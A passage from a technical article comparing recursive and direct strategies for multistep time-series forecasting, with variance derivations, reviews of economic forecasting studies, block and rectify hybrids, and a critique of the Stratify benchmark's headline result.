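The direct strategy regresses $y_{t+2}$ on $y_t$. The true relationship is

$$y_{t+2}=\varphi^2y_t+u_t,\qquad u_t=\varepsilon_{t+2}+\varphi\,\varepsilon_{t+1}$$

and the error in the estimated coefficient is $\sum y_tu_t\,/\sum y_t^2$. Let V = s²/(1 − φ²) be the variance of the series. The denominator is close to TV. Each term in the numerator has variance Vs²(1 + φ²). But the terms are not independent, because $u_t$ and $u_{t+1}$ both contain the shock $\varepsilon_{t+2}$. Their covariance is φs², and the covariance of $y_t$ and $y_{t+1}$ is φV, so neighbouring terms have a covariance of φ²Vs². Each term has two neighbours, which adds 2φ²Vs². Dividing the total by TV² gives

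$$\text{Var}_{\text{direct}}\approx\frac{Vs^2(1+\varphi^2+2\varphi^2)}{TV^2}=\frac{(1-\varphi^2)(1+3\varphi^2)}{T}$$

The direct variance is larger by (1 − φ²)²/T for any φ between −1 and 1. It is 75% higher at φ = 0.5 but only 6% higher at φ = 0.9.

The 75% higher variance affects only a small part of the forecast error. Multiplying the coefficient's variance by V gives the squared error it adds to the forecast, which is 4φ²s²/T for the recursive forecast and (1 + 3φ²)s²/T for the direct one. With φ = 0.5, s = 1 and T = 50 observations, these are 0.020 and 0.035. The irreducible squared error at two steps is 1.25, so the direct forecast's total squared error is only about 1% higher.

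In *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order*, Ing (2004) derives the same two error terms as a special case of a more general result. If both strategies use the same number of lags, and at least as many as the true process has, the recursive forecast has the lower estimation error at every horizon beyond the first. Somalwar and colleagues prove a similar ordering for systems of several measured quantities. They also find that the gap disappears for a single series as φ approaches 1, but can persist in a system where one quantity fades faster than the others.

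### Weighing a missing lag against extra estimation error

A forecaster rarely knows whether a second lag matters. Suppose its true coefficient is a small number b. Ing's formulas, combined with the loss from leaving the lag out, give the approximate two-step squared error above the irreducible minimum. The table uses φ = 0.5, s = 1 and T = 100.

| Forecast | Extra squared error | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
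|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, one lag | b² + 4φ²/T | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Direct, one lag | φ²b² + (1 + 3φ²)/T | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Recursive, two lags | (1 + 4φ²)/T | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Direct, two lags | (2 + 4φ²)/T | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The first three forecasts tie when b is 1/√T, which is 0.1 here and roughly equal to the standard error of an estimate of b. The recursive forecast with one lag is best when b is smaller than this, and the one with two lags is best when b is larger. The direct forecast with one lag is never the best of the four, but it limits the error caused by leaving out a lag that matters. A forecaster whose only problem is a missing lag should therefore try adding it before switching to a direct forecast.

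An exception can arise when a direct forecast needs fewer lags than the true model has. If each week's admissions depend only on admissions two weeks earlier, with a coefficient of 0.8, a forecaster needs only this week's value to predict the week after next. A standard recursive model estimates two coefficients where the direct model estimates one, and the forecast error that comes from estimating them is 64% higher. In Ing's three-step examples, the direct forecast uses one lag and the recursive forecast uses two. The direct forecast's estimation error is about a third lower than the recursive forecast's when the true coefficients are 0.9 and −0.81, but 76% higher when they are 0.5 and −0.25.

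The better choice therefore depends on coefficients that the forecaster doesn't know. Ing proposes choosing the strategy and the number of lags together. The forecaster uses each combination to forecast past values from only the data available at the time, adds up the squared h-step errors, and picks the combination with the smallest total. Ing proves that with enough data this procedure finds the best combination for a stationary series. *Toward optimal multistep forecasts in non-stationary autoregressions* (2009) addresses the same problem for series that don't return to a mean.

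### Short, wandering series

Some of the largest gains from direct forecasting come from short series of this second kind. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, study

$$y_t=\tau+y_{t-1}+\zeta_t+\theta\zeta_{t-1}$$

where τ is a steady drift, ζ is a random shock, and θ is negative, so that most of each shock reverses in the next period. With θ = −0.9, a shock of 10 raises the series by 10 at first but by only 1 in the long run. A slowly moving level measured with a lot of noise behaves in this way.

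In Chevillon and Hendry's simulations, the forecaster fits an intercept and one lag, and ignores the reversal. The true coefficient on the lag is 1. But in a short sample, a series whose shocks keep reversing looks as though it returns quickly to a fixed mean, so the estimated coefficient can be far too low. Recursion then raises this estimate to higher powers and combines it with a wrong intercept. Chevillon and Hendry simulated 10,000 datasets of 25 observations for each setting. Recursion compared worst with the direct forecast when θ was close to −1 and the drift was small. Its squared error at four steps was then 2.2 times the direct forecast's.

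That figure is the highest in a wide range. At four steps, direct forecasts had an advantage only when θ was below about −0.3, and the gains shrank as samples grew. Chevillon and Hendry recommend direct estimation when a series wanders or has breaks and the sample is too small for reliable inference. In a 2007 literature survey, *Direct Multi-step Estimation and Forecasting*, Chevillon also names non-stationarity as a main reason to use direct estimation.

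Chevillon and Hendry also argue, probably wrongly, that direct estimation can be more accurate in large samples even when the series is stationary and the model is correct. Their variance formula includes only half of the covariance between neighbouring errors. At two steps it gives (1 − φ²)(1 + 2φ²)/T for the direct coefficient, which is below the recursive variance whenever φ is above 0.71. Including all of the covariance replaces 1 + 2φ² with the 1 + 3φ² derived above, and the advantage disappears, in line with Ing's result. They acknowledge that earlier simulations of correct, stationary models had found direct estimation less accurate.

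### Feeding an average into a curved model

Recursion has another problem when the model is nonlinear, and more data doesn't fix it. Suppose next week's value is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the value the week after is on average the square of next week's. A recursive forecast squares the mean of next week's value, which is 1, and gets 1. But the square is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2.25, so the correct forecast is 1.25. The forecast is too low by 0.25, the variance of next week's value, because the average of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance.

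For a smooth function f and shocks with variance σ², the correct two-step forecast is approximately

$$f\big(f(y_t)\big)+\tfrac12\sigma^2f''$$

where f″ measures the curvature of f at the one-step forecast. Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, derive this second term and show that a recursive forecast leaves it out even if the forecaster has estimated f perfectly. In a linear model f″ is zero and nothing is lost. If growth slows as case counts rise, f″ is negative and the recursive forecast is too high.

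A direct model avoids the bias if it is flexible enough, because the forecaster fits it to what actually happened two weeks later. The alternative is to keep the one-step model and simulate:

1. Make the one-step forecast and add a shock drawn at random from the model's past one-step errors.
2. Feed the result back into the model, and add another random shock. Continue to the last horizon.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and average the simulated values at each horizon.

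In the example above, the average of 1,000 simulated paths would be within about 0.06 of 1.25 in 95% of attempts. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* (Wu and Politis, 2023) uses this kind of simulation to construct the best forecast for nonlinear models, which is the mean of the simulated values for squared error and the median for absolute error. The same paths also give forecast ranges, but these tend to be too narrow in small samples because a model fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data. Wu and Politis correct for this by drawing the shocks from the model's errors on observations left out of the fitting. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) extends the approach to models where the forecaster doesn't specify the form of f in advance.

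Simulation removes the averaging bias but not the effects of a wrong model. For instance, if the one-step errors are related to each other, drawing them independently will produce paths with the wrong spread.

Direct models also have difficulty with nonlinear series, because the function they must learn can become much more complicated as the horizon grows. In the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), next period's value plotted against the current value is a curve with one peak, while the curve for five periods ahead has 16. A recursive model has to learn only the single-peaked curve, although applying it repeatedly will magnify any error in it. Ben Taieb and Atiya note that recursion breaks a hard problem into more manageable pieces, which may help with highly nonlinear series.

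### Forecasts that don't fit together

Fitting a separate model for each horizon can produce forecasts that don't make sense as a sequence. For example, the model for three weeks ahead might predict a total of 940 flu admissions since the start of the season, and the model for four weeks ahead 925, although a running total can't fall. Neither model is necessarily bad, since both numbers may be well within the usual error. Forecasts of weekly counts can't conflict so plainly, but they may jump up and down in a way that the past data never did. Ben Taieb and Atiya attribute such irregularities to very different models at neighbouring horizons, and add that separate fitting raises the variance of the forecasts when data are scarce.

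Separate models also don't capture how errors at different horizons are related, which matters for totals. If the forecasts for weeks one and two each have a typical error of 10 admissions, the typical error of their sum is 20 if the two errors always match, about 14 if they are independent, and zero if they always cancel. Simulated paths from a recursive model show which of these cases is closest to the truth, if the model and its shocks are realistic. Direct methods can partly address the problem by using multi-output models or forecasting in blocks.

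### Does recursion mean high bias and low variance?

Forecasters often summarise this by saying that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, while direct forecasts have low bias and high variance. Bias here means a consistent error that more data wouldn't remove, and variance means how much the forecast would change with a different sample of past data. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, says that for linear models, recursive forecasts benefit from more efficient estimates if the model is correct, while direct forecasts are more robust if it isn't. It adds that the best strategy in a given case is an empirical question.

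Green and colleagues dispute the rule. They divide the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts:

- the irreducible error;
- a structural gap, which is the distance between the best possible forecast and the best one that the chosen type of model can produce;
- estimation variance, which is the distance between that best version of the model and the one the forecaster actually fits.

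For linear models, they argue that the structural gap is the same under both strategies. Their proof covers two lags and two steps. A one-step model with coefficients b₁ and b₂ has two-step coefficients of b₁² + b₂ and b₁b₂. To match any given pair of direct coefficients, c₁ and c₂, the forecaster has to solve

$$b_1^3-c_1b_1+c_2=0$$

and a cubic equation always has at least one real solution. So recursion can reproduce every direct forecast in this case.

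The result doesn't hold for linear models in general. If a one-lag model has one-step coefficient b, its recursive two-step coefficient is b², which can't be negative. Suppose the true series is $y_{t+1}=-0.5\,y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t+1}$. The best direct coefficient at two steps is −0.5, and its squared error is 75% of the series' variance. One-lag recursion does best with b set to zero, which predicts the mean and has a squared error of 100% of the variance. The proof's algebra extends to any even number of lags, but it can fail when the number of lags is odd and the number of steps is even.

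The equality of the structural gaps also matters less than it might seem, because it concerns only the best model of each type. In the earlier example with true coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5, a one-lag recursive model could match the direct coefficient of 0.68 by using b = 0.82. Fitting one-step errors gives b = 0.6 instead, which makes the two-step error 19% higher. The decomposition counts this loss as estimation variance, even though it would remain with unlimited data. Most people would call it bias, and this is what the traditional rule means by bias.

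For nonlinear models, Green and colleagues argue that recursion can produce a richer set of forecasts. They take a one-step model with an interaction between this week and last week:

$$\hat y_{t+1}=b_1y_t+b_2y_{t-1}+b_3y_ty_{t-1}$$

Applying it twice gives

$$\hat y_{t+2}=(b_1^2+b_2)\,y_t+b_1b_2\,y_{t-1}+b_3(b_1+b_2)\,y_ty_{t-1}+b_1b_3\,y_t^2+b_3^2\,y_t^2y_{t-1}$$

The paper incorrectly gives the first two coefficients as b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂. With b₁ = 0.3, b₂ = 0.5, b₃ = 0.1, $y_t$ = 2 and $y_{t-1}$ = 1, applying the model twice gives 1.65, as does the corrected formula, but the printed formula gives 1.72. The paper's appendix repeats the wrong coefficients in its description of a simulation that measures how close each strategy comes to randomly chosen targets, so the simulation's numbers may be wrong.

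The general point still holds after the correction. The recursive forecast contains two terms, $y_t^2$ and $y_t^2y_{t-1}$, that a direct model with the original three terms lacks. If the true two-step relationship has those terms, recursion can have lower bias. But recursion still has only three adjustable numbers to control five coefficients, so it will do worse on other series. A forecaster who suspects that squares matter can also add them to the direct model.

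On variance, Green and colleagues show that the recursive forecast's estimation variance is approximately the one-step variance times an amplification factor:

$$A_h=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J_h\,\Sigma\,J_h^{\top}\tilde Q)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\,Q)}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated one-step parameters, and $J_h$ contains the derivatives of the h-step coefficients with respect to those parameters. Q and $\tilde Q$ are the average products of the inputs to the one-step and h-step forecasts, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In simulations of two-lag series with almost no measurement noise, the formula matched the actual variance nearly perfectly. It became less accurate as measurement noise grew and biased the one-step estimates.

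For the AR(1), the factor is the square of the hφ^(h−1) given earlier, or 4φ² at two steps. That is 3.24 when φ = 0.9 and 0.36 when φ = 0.3. A large factor isn't evidence for direct forecasts, because their variance grows too. Their factor is 1 + 3φ², which is 3.43 when φ = 0.9 and 1.27 when φ = 0.3. Green and colleagues also offer a simplified formula for the direct forecast that assumes independent errors, but two-step errors from neighbouring weeks share a shock, so they aren't independent. The formula would give a factor of 1 + φ², or 1.81 at φ = 0.9, and would wrongly make the direct forecast look better than the recursive one.

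Green and colleagues then tested neural networks on ETTm1, a standard dataset of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes. The networks used the last 50 readings to predict the next two, and had only two hidden units so that network size, not the amount of data, would limit their accuracy. The researchers trained recursive and direct networks 50 times each from different random starting points, at a range of sample sizes. Contrary to the traditional rule, the recursive network had the lower average error on both training and test data when samples were large, and its test error varied more between runs at every sample size.

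The test did not closely match the strategies that the rule describes, though. Green and colleagues trained the recursive network on its errors over both steps, so it avoided the usual handicap of one-step fitting. The direct network was a single model that predicted both steps from the same two hidden units, whereas a true direct strategy would have used a separate network for each step. They also measured variance as the spread of the overall error across random starting points, not as the change in the forecasts with a different sample of past data. A two-step forecast is also too short to provide much evidence about long horizons.

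Ben Taieb and Atiya had already found reasons to doubt the rule's claim that recursion has lower variance. Their analysis of nonlinear models suggests that recursion generally has both higher variance and higher bias than a direct strategy when the fitted function is steep or strongly curved, because each pass through the model then magnifies the errors of the one before. They still expect recursion to do well on very short series, where a direct strategy has few training examples for its longest horizons. The claim about variance is therefore safest for a correctly specified linear model, where the recursive forecast has lower variance and no extra bias.

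## Which strategy has done better in economic data

Theory does not settle whether recursive or direct forecasts are more accurate. Recursive forecasts did better in the best-known large test on real data, though a later rerun on newer data weakened that result.

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including industrial production, employment, housing starts, interest rates and consumer prices. They forecast each series 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Most forecasts began in January 1979, and they refitted every model each month using only earlier observations. For example, their forecasts for the twelve months of 1985 used data up to December 1984. (They used revised figures, however, not the ones published at the time.)

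They modelled monthly changes because most of the series have trends. The recursive forecast adds up the predicted changes for each month, while the direct forecast predicts the whole 3-month or 24-month change in one regression. They tried 4 lags, 12 lags, and a number up to 12 chosen by each of two standard criteria, AIC and BIC. Both criteria reward a good fit and penalise extra lags, and BIC penalises them more.

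For each series, the ratio is the direct forecast's mean squared error divided by the recursive forecast's, so a ratio below 1 means the direct forecast was more accurate. The table gives the average ratios for the fixed lag lengths.

| Series | Lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
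| Prices, wages and money (35) | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money (35) | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All others (135) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| All others (135) | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

Up to a year ahead, the choice between direct and recursive forecasts made little difference for the average series. At 24 months it mattered more, and direct forecasts were more likely to be much worse than much better. With 12 lags, their squared error was at least 29% higher than that of recursive forecasts for a tenth of the series, and at least 7% lower for another tenth. Recursive forecasts with lags chosen by AIC had the lowest average error, or tied for it, at every horizon.

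### Why direct forecasts lost ground at longer horizons

Direct forecasts did worse relative to iterated forecasts as the horizon grew, even though forecasters often recommend direct models for long horizons. Marcellino and colleagues conclude that the one-month models were good approximations, so direct forecasts had little bias to remove, and their higher estimation error outweighed the benefit.

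A simple case shows why the horizon matters. Suppose monthly changes are pure noise with variance s², so the true coefficient on every lag is zero and any other estimate is a mistake. The irreducible squared error for an h-month change is hs². With p lags and T months of data, the estimated lag coefficients add approximately these shares to it:

$$\text{direct: }\frac{p}{T}\qquad\qquad \text{recursive: }\frac{p(p+1)}{2hT}\quad(h\ge p)$$

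With 12 lags and 360 months of data, the direct forecast's extra error is 3.3% at every horizon. The recursive forecast's extra error falls from 3.1% at 3 months to 1.8% at 12 months and 0.9% at 24 months. A recursive model's false coefficients have almost no effect on its forecasts beyond the first p months, where p is the number of lags, because the model is then multiplying small numbers together. The direct model estimates new coefficients for the whole 24-month change, and the noise in that change makes them less precise.

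This explains the direction of the result but not its size, because it implies a ratio of about 1.02 at 24 months, while the actual average was 1.10. Marcellino and colleagues also simulated 200 datasets in which the recursive model was correct. With 12 lags, the direct forecasts' average performance was almost never as bad in the simulations as in the real data. Changes in the real economy may explain part of the difference, because the simulations kept each series' coefficients fixed. Twenty years of data contain only ten separate two-year periods, so one unusual episode, such as the 1973–74 oil shock, could strongly affect a 24-month regression.

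### Why prices and wages were different

For prices, wages and money, the direct forecast with 4 lags had a squared error 13% lower than the recursive one twelve months ahead. But increasing the recursive model's lags from 4 to 12 helped more than switching strategy, cutting its squared error by 20% on average. A direct forecast with 12 lags reduced the error by only one more percentage point.

These series need many lags because one month's inflation is a noisy measure of the underlying rate. Food prices may jump in March because of a bad harvest and fall back in April, so a forecaster must average many months. Suppose 90% of each shock to inflation reverses the next month. The best forecast is then a weighted average of past inflation in which each month counts 90% as much as the month after it. The latest four months carry 34% of the total weight, so a model with 4 lags leaves out most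 of the useful history. The latest twelve months carry 72%.

Marcellino and colleagues fitted models of this general kind to the eight price and wage series for which a direct forecast helped most. The coefficient that corresponds to the 90% ranged from 0.66 for producer prices of intermediate materials to 0.93 for consumer food prices. These fitted models are close to the process for which Chevillon and Hendry found gains from direct forecasts.

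Long lags may also explain a more recent result. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, was relatively inaccurate at short horizons for US and euro area inflation but competitive at six and twelve months. The paper attributes this improvement to the model's longer inflation lags but does not isolate their effect.

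For the other 135 series, using 12 lags instead of 4 raised the recursive forecast's squared error by only 1% to 5% on average. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of series she has can therefore start with many lags without losing much accuracy.

### Shorter histories and more predictors

*Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2010) reused the 170 series but fitted each model to only the latest 120 or 240 months. With lags chosen by AIC, the direct forecast had a higher average squared error at 24 months than the recursive forecast, by 21% when models were fitted to 120 months of data and by 9% with 240. At three months, the difference was 1.5% with 120 months of data and almost zero with 240.

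They also tried models with more predictors, condensing the 170 series into five summary series called factors, one for each category, such as employment or interest rates. A recursive model must forecast these factors as well as the target, while a direct model needs only their current and past values. With 120 months of data, recursion was still better at every horizon when AIC chose the model. With 240 months, the direct forecast's average squared error was about 3% lower at three and six months and 1% lower at twelve, but 1.5% higher at 24.

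The average masks a large failure by the recursive factor model on prices, wages and money. At 24 months, its squared bias for these series was larger than the entire squared error of a recursive forecast from the series' own past. The direct factor model's squared bias was about a fifth as large. The cause was probably the missing-lag problem again, because the factor models could use at most two lags, far too few for these series. For the other 135 series, with 240 months of data, the recursive factor model was the most accurate on average at horizons of six months or more.

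Pesaran and colleagues simulated a chain of three factors to see how wrong a recursive model has to be before direct forecasts are more accurate. The third factor affects the second, the second affects the first, and only the first affects the target directly. A model chosen for its one-step forecasts can easily miss the third factor, which takes three steps to reach the target. With 240 observations and a highly predictable target, the direct forecast's squared error was 10% lower than the recursive forecast's at three steps but 3% higher at 24. They conclude that misspecification has to be quite large before direct forecasts do better.

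### Do the results hold in a later period?

McCracken and McGillicuddy (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts*, studied forecasts that assume a future path for another variable. For example, a central bank may forecast what inflation would be if interest rates followed a particular path, and regulators use similar forecasts to test whether banks could survive a recession.

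The usual method is recursive. The forecaster fits a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series from the recent values of all of them, makes an ordinary forecast, and then adjusts it for the gap between the assumed path and the path the model predicted. The direct method uses a single regression on recent values of both series and on the assumed path itself. This regression can require many coefficients, such as 49 with 12 lags and a 24-month path.

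McCracken and McGillicuddy compared the methods on 2,000 pairs drawn from 121 monthly US series. They used the other variable's actual future values as the assumed path, so the results measure only how well each method forecasts when given a correct path. For 1979–2002, the average ratio with 4 lags was 1.00 at 3 months, 1.04 at 12 and 1.11 at 24. For 2003–2016, with models fitted only to data from 1984 onward, it was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.01 at the same horizons.

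They then repeated the test for ordinary forecasts, with no assumed path, and found a larger shift. The table gives the average ratios of direct to recursive squared error.

| Data used for fitting starts in | Forecasts tested on | All series, 4 lags, 12 months | All series, 4 lags, 24 months | Prices, wages and money, 12 lags, 12 months | Prices, wages and money, 12 lags, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
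| 1959 | 1979–2002 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1959 | 2003–2016 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 1984 | 2003–2016 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

In the later period, using 12 lags no longer removed the advantage of direct forecasts for prices, wages and money. A longer data history can't be the whole reason, because direct forecasts did best when the models had the shorter history. Greater misspecification doesn't seem to explain it either, since McCracken and McGillicuddy generally found less of it when they tested models fitted to the calmer period after 1984. They suggest that simple direct models cope better when little is predictable, but their evidence was mixed.

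The later result is less certain than its size suggests. The test period contains only seven separate two-year periods, and one of them includes the 2008 financial crisis. For prices, wages and money with 12 lags, the direct forecast's squared error was 31% lower on average at 24 months, but on a standard test it was significantly more accurate in only 8.6% of individual comparisons, and recursion was in 0.6%. Still, the ranking from 1979–2002 may not apply to a forecaster's own data.

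*Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) also reports that direct methods did better for Thai inflation at longer horizons. But it compared different kinds of models, so the strategy may not explain the whole difference. One of its recursive models also became more competitive as the horizon grew.

### The same choice when estimating the effect of a shock

Economists face the same choice when they estimate how a shock affects the economy over time, such as how output changes over the three years after an unexpected rise in interest rates. The recursive method is to fit a VAR and follow the shock forward one step at a time. The direct method, which economists call a local projection, is to regress output at each later date on the shock.

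Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Local Projections or VARs?*, explain that the two methods usually give similar answers up to a horizon equal to the number of lags. A VAR with 12 monthly lags captures the relationships in the data up to about twelve months apart and extrapolates beyond that. This fits the results of Marcellino and colleagues with 12 lags, where direct and recursive errors were within 3% of each other on average up to twelve months and 10% apart at 24 months.

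In *Local Projections vs. VARs* (2021), Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf simulated thousands of economies designed to resemble US data. Local projections had lower bias than VARs but much higher variance at intermediate and long horizons. Montiel Olea and colleagues agree that VARs with few lags usually have the lower squared error, but advise against them because their bias makes the stated confidence intervals unreliable. They recommend local projections or VARs with very many lags.

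A forecaster who wants the lowest squared error has less reason to follow this advice. Estimation error is also usually a small part of her total error. But when an economist estimates the effect of a shock, the coefficient is the result, so any error in estimating it is an error in the result.

*Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) develops a criterion for choosing a strategy separately at each horizon. It estimates the expected squared error of every combination of strategy, number of lags and amount of shrinkage. Shrinkage pulls the coefficients towards preset values to make them less sensitive to noise. In simulations, choosing this way added little error when the model was correct and substantially reduced the error when it wasn't. Shrinkage often narrowed the gap between the two strategies, so a direct forecast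 that does badly may only need more shrinkage.

They also applied their methods to 1,000 seven-variable models of the US economy. The best settings for forecasting were quite different from the best settings for estimating the effects of shocks, so success at one task isn't good evidence of success at the other.

### A procedure for choosing

González-Casasús and Schorfheide note that forecasters can also choose by testing on data left out of the fitting. This takes more computing than a formula but is easy to check:

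1. **Fit a recursive model with generous lags.** For monthly data, start with 12 or let AIC choose up to 12. Remove any strong trend first, usually by modelling changes. If the one-step errors are still correlated with each other, try more lags.
2. **Fit a direct rival at each horizon.** Give it the same inputs, but choose its lags by how well it predicts at that horizon. Train it only on outcomes already known at the origin. For a twelve-month forecast made in December 1984, the last training example pairs inputs from December 1983 with the outcome in December 1984.
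3. **Repeat both at many past origins.** At each horizon, divide the direct forecast's mean squared error by the recursive forecast's, using the same target dates for both.
4. **Check whether any gain persists.** Calculate the ratio separately for the earlier and later origins. Switch to the direct forecast only at horizons where it wins clearly in both halves and neighbouring horizons show a similar gain.
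5. **Average the two forecasts if the evidence is mixed.** The average's squared error can't be higher than the mean of the two squared errors. If the direct forecast turns out to be 10% worse, the average will be at most 5% worse than recursion.

A ratio of 0.98 is rarely a good reason to maintain a separate model for every horizon. Even a ratio of 0.85 at a 24-month horizon is weak evidence if the test covers ten years, because ten years contain only five separate two-year periods.

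With ten years of monthly data or less, recursion is the better starting point, especially for horizons beyond a year. Direct forecasts have a better chance when there are at least twenty years of data, the horizon is a year or less, and the recursive model has a fault that extra lags don't fix. Signs of such a fault include one-step errors that remain correlated and long-range forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. The later results for prices and wages are a reason to test direct forecasts at longer horizons too, even when the recursive model has no obvious fault.

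The choice of strategy sometimes depends on the predictors, because a recursive model needs future values of every input, and some inputs are as hard to forecast as the target. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses recursion for five standard models of how much asset prices fluctuate, but fits direct regressions where a model has extra predictors that it can't forecast. Similarly, a flu forecaster who uses this week's school absences would have to forecast absences for weeks one to three before she could forecast week four recursively.

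## Predicting in blocks and training for long horizons

To forecast electricity demand for the next 24 hours, a forecaster can apply a one-hour model 24 times or fit 24 separate models, one for each hour. She can also fit a multi-output model, which returns several future steps at once. For example, she could fit one that returns all 24 hours, or one that returns six hours and apply it four times. The number of steps a model returns at once is its block length.

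Both basic strategies can predict in blocks. In block recursion, one model predicts a block and then uses that prediction as input for the next. In a block direct strategy, each block has its own model, which uses only observed data. There are also two common hybrids. DirRec (short for direct-recursive) has a separate model for each block, but each model also takes the earlier predictions as input. Rectify starts with a recursive forecast and adds a correction from direct models that predict its errors.

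The table shows how many models the forecaster has to train for a 24-step forecast and how many times she feeds predictions back in as input.

| Strategy | Models: blocks of 1 | Blocks of 6 | Blocks of 24 | Feedbacks: blocks of 1 | Blocks of 6 | Blocks of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Direct | 24 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DirRec | 24 | 4 | 1 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
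| Rectify | 25 | 5 | 2 | 23 | 3 | 0 |

With a block length of 24, the recursive, direct and DirRec strategies all become the same multi-output model.

A multi-output model is sometimes equivalent to a set of direct models. An ordinary linear regression with 24 outputs gives exactly the same coefficients as 24 separate regressions on the same data. The strategies differ only when the outputs share something, such as the hidden layer of a neural network. Sharing can reduce estimation error because the data for all 24 hours help to fit the shared part. It can also make forecasts worse if demand an hour ahead depends on different things from demand 24 hours ahead.

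*A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes a version of DirRec in which the forecaster trains the model for hour three on the real values for hours one and two, and replaces them with predictions only when making a forecast. Each model is therefore still a one-step model, but with a longer history than the one before.

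Rectify can be applied to the earlier example, in which hospital admissions depend on the last two weeks but the forecaster uses only this week's value. Her recursive forecast for two weeks ahead multiplies this week's distance from the mean by 0.36, but the best multiplier is 0.68. To correct it, she makes the same forecast from many past weeks, records the errors, and regresses them on the value in the week each forecast was made. The regression slope is 0.32, and adding this to 0.36 gives 0.68.

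That is exactly the direct forecast, so plain linear rectification gains nothing over direct forecasting. Its advantage comes from shrinkage, which forecasters use when data are scarce. If she halves the correction, the multiplier is 0.52 and the squared error is 0.56 of the series' variance, compared with 0.64 for recursion and 0.54 for the best forecast. If she halves the direct coefficient instead, the multiplier is 0.34 and the error is 0.65. Shrinking a correction moves the forecast towards the recursive one, while shrinking a direct forecast moves it towards the mean. (She should measure the errors on weeks left out of the fitting, because a flexible model's errors on its own training data are too small.)

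### The NN5 cash-machine comparison

Ben Taieb and colleagues ran an early large test of these strategies on data from the NN5 forecasting competition. The data cover about two years of daily withdrawals from each of 111 cash machines in the UK, and the task was to forecast the next 56 days. All the forecasts used a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past stretches most similar to the present and averages what followed them. The researchers tested each strategy with and without removing seasonal patterns, with and without selecting inputs, and with three ways of choosing or averaging the number of neighbours.

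These are the average percentage errors in the competition period for two of the twelve set-ups. Each percentage is the error divided by the average of the forecast and the outcome.

| Strategy | Seasonal patterns left in, all inputs, single best number of neighbours | Seasonal patterns removed, selected inputs, averaged over numbers of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 24.2 | 21.4 |
| Direct | 24.5 | 21.5 |
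| DirRec | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Multi-output | 21.9 | 20.3 |

A multi-output or block direct strategy had the lowest error in all twelve set-ups, and recursion beat the plain direct strategy in nine. Removing the seasonal patterns mattered about as much as the choice of strategy. It fully corrected DirRec's poor accuracy, which may have arisen because DirRec's long list of inputs makes similar past stretches hard to find.

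The multi-output result may depend heavily on the nearest-neighbour method. With the same inputs, direct and multi-output forecasts rank the past stretches in the same order, and both average what followed the closest ones. They can differ in how many stretches they average. The direct strategy chooses this number separately for each of the 56 days, while the multi-output strategy chooses it once, using all the days together. The multi-output advantage may therefore come mostly from steadier tuning, and a forecaster using direct models could get some of the same benefit by choosing one number for all horizons.

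The researchers chose the final set-up that had the lowest error in an earlier period, 18.8%, and then scored it on the competition period, where its error was 20.3%. That would have narrowly beaten the best machine-learning entry, at 20.4%.

### How much of Stratify's 84% comes from searching?

Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) made a much larger comparison in *Stratify*, which generalises rectify. Any strategy can make the first forecast, any strategy can predict its errors, and the two can have different block lengths. The researchers tested these pairs on 18 datasets, at horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, with five types of model: random forests, transformers, and three other kinds of neural network. They used three random starting points for each combination of dataset, horizon and model, making 1,080 experiments. In over 84% of them, the best new pair had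 a lower error than the best existing strategy.

However, the new pairs were more likely to win by chance because there were far more of them. A ten-step forecast allows block lengths of 1, 2, 5 and 10. For four of the five model types, the researchers tested only recursive strategies and pairs of recursive strategies, because training the others would have taken too long. That gave four existing strategies and 16 new pairs. If all 20 were equally good, a new pair would win 80% of the time by chance. For the remaining model type, a simple neural network called a multilayer perceptron, they tested all 11 existing strategies, including the original rectify, and all 99 new pairs, so the equivalent figure is 90%. The average over the five model types is 82%, and it would be no lower at longer horizons, which allow at least as many block lengths.

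So the 84% is close to what we would expect by chance. It also means that, for four of the five model types, "existing strategies" did not include direct forecasts with more than one block.

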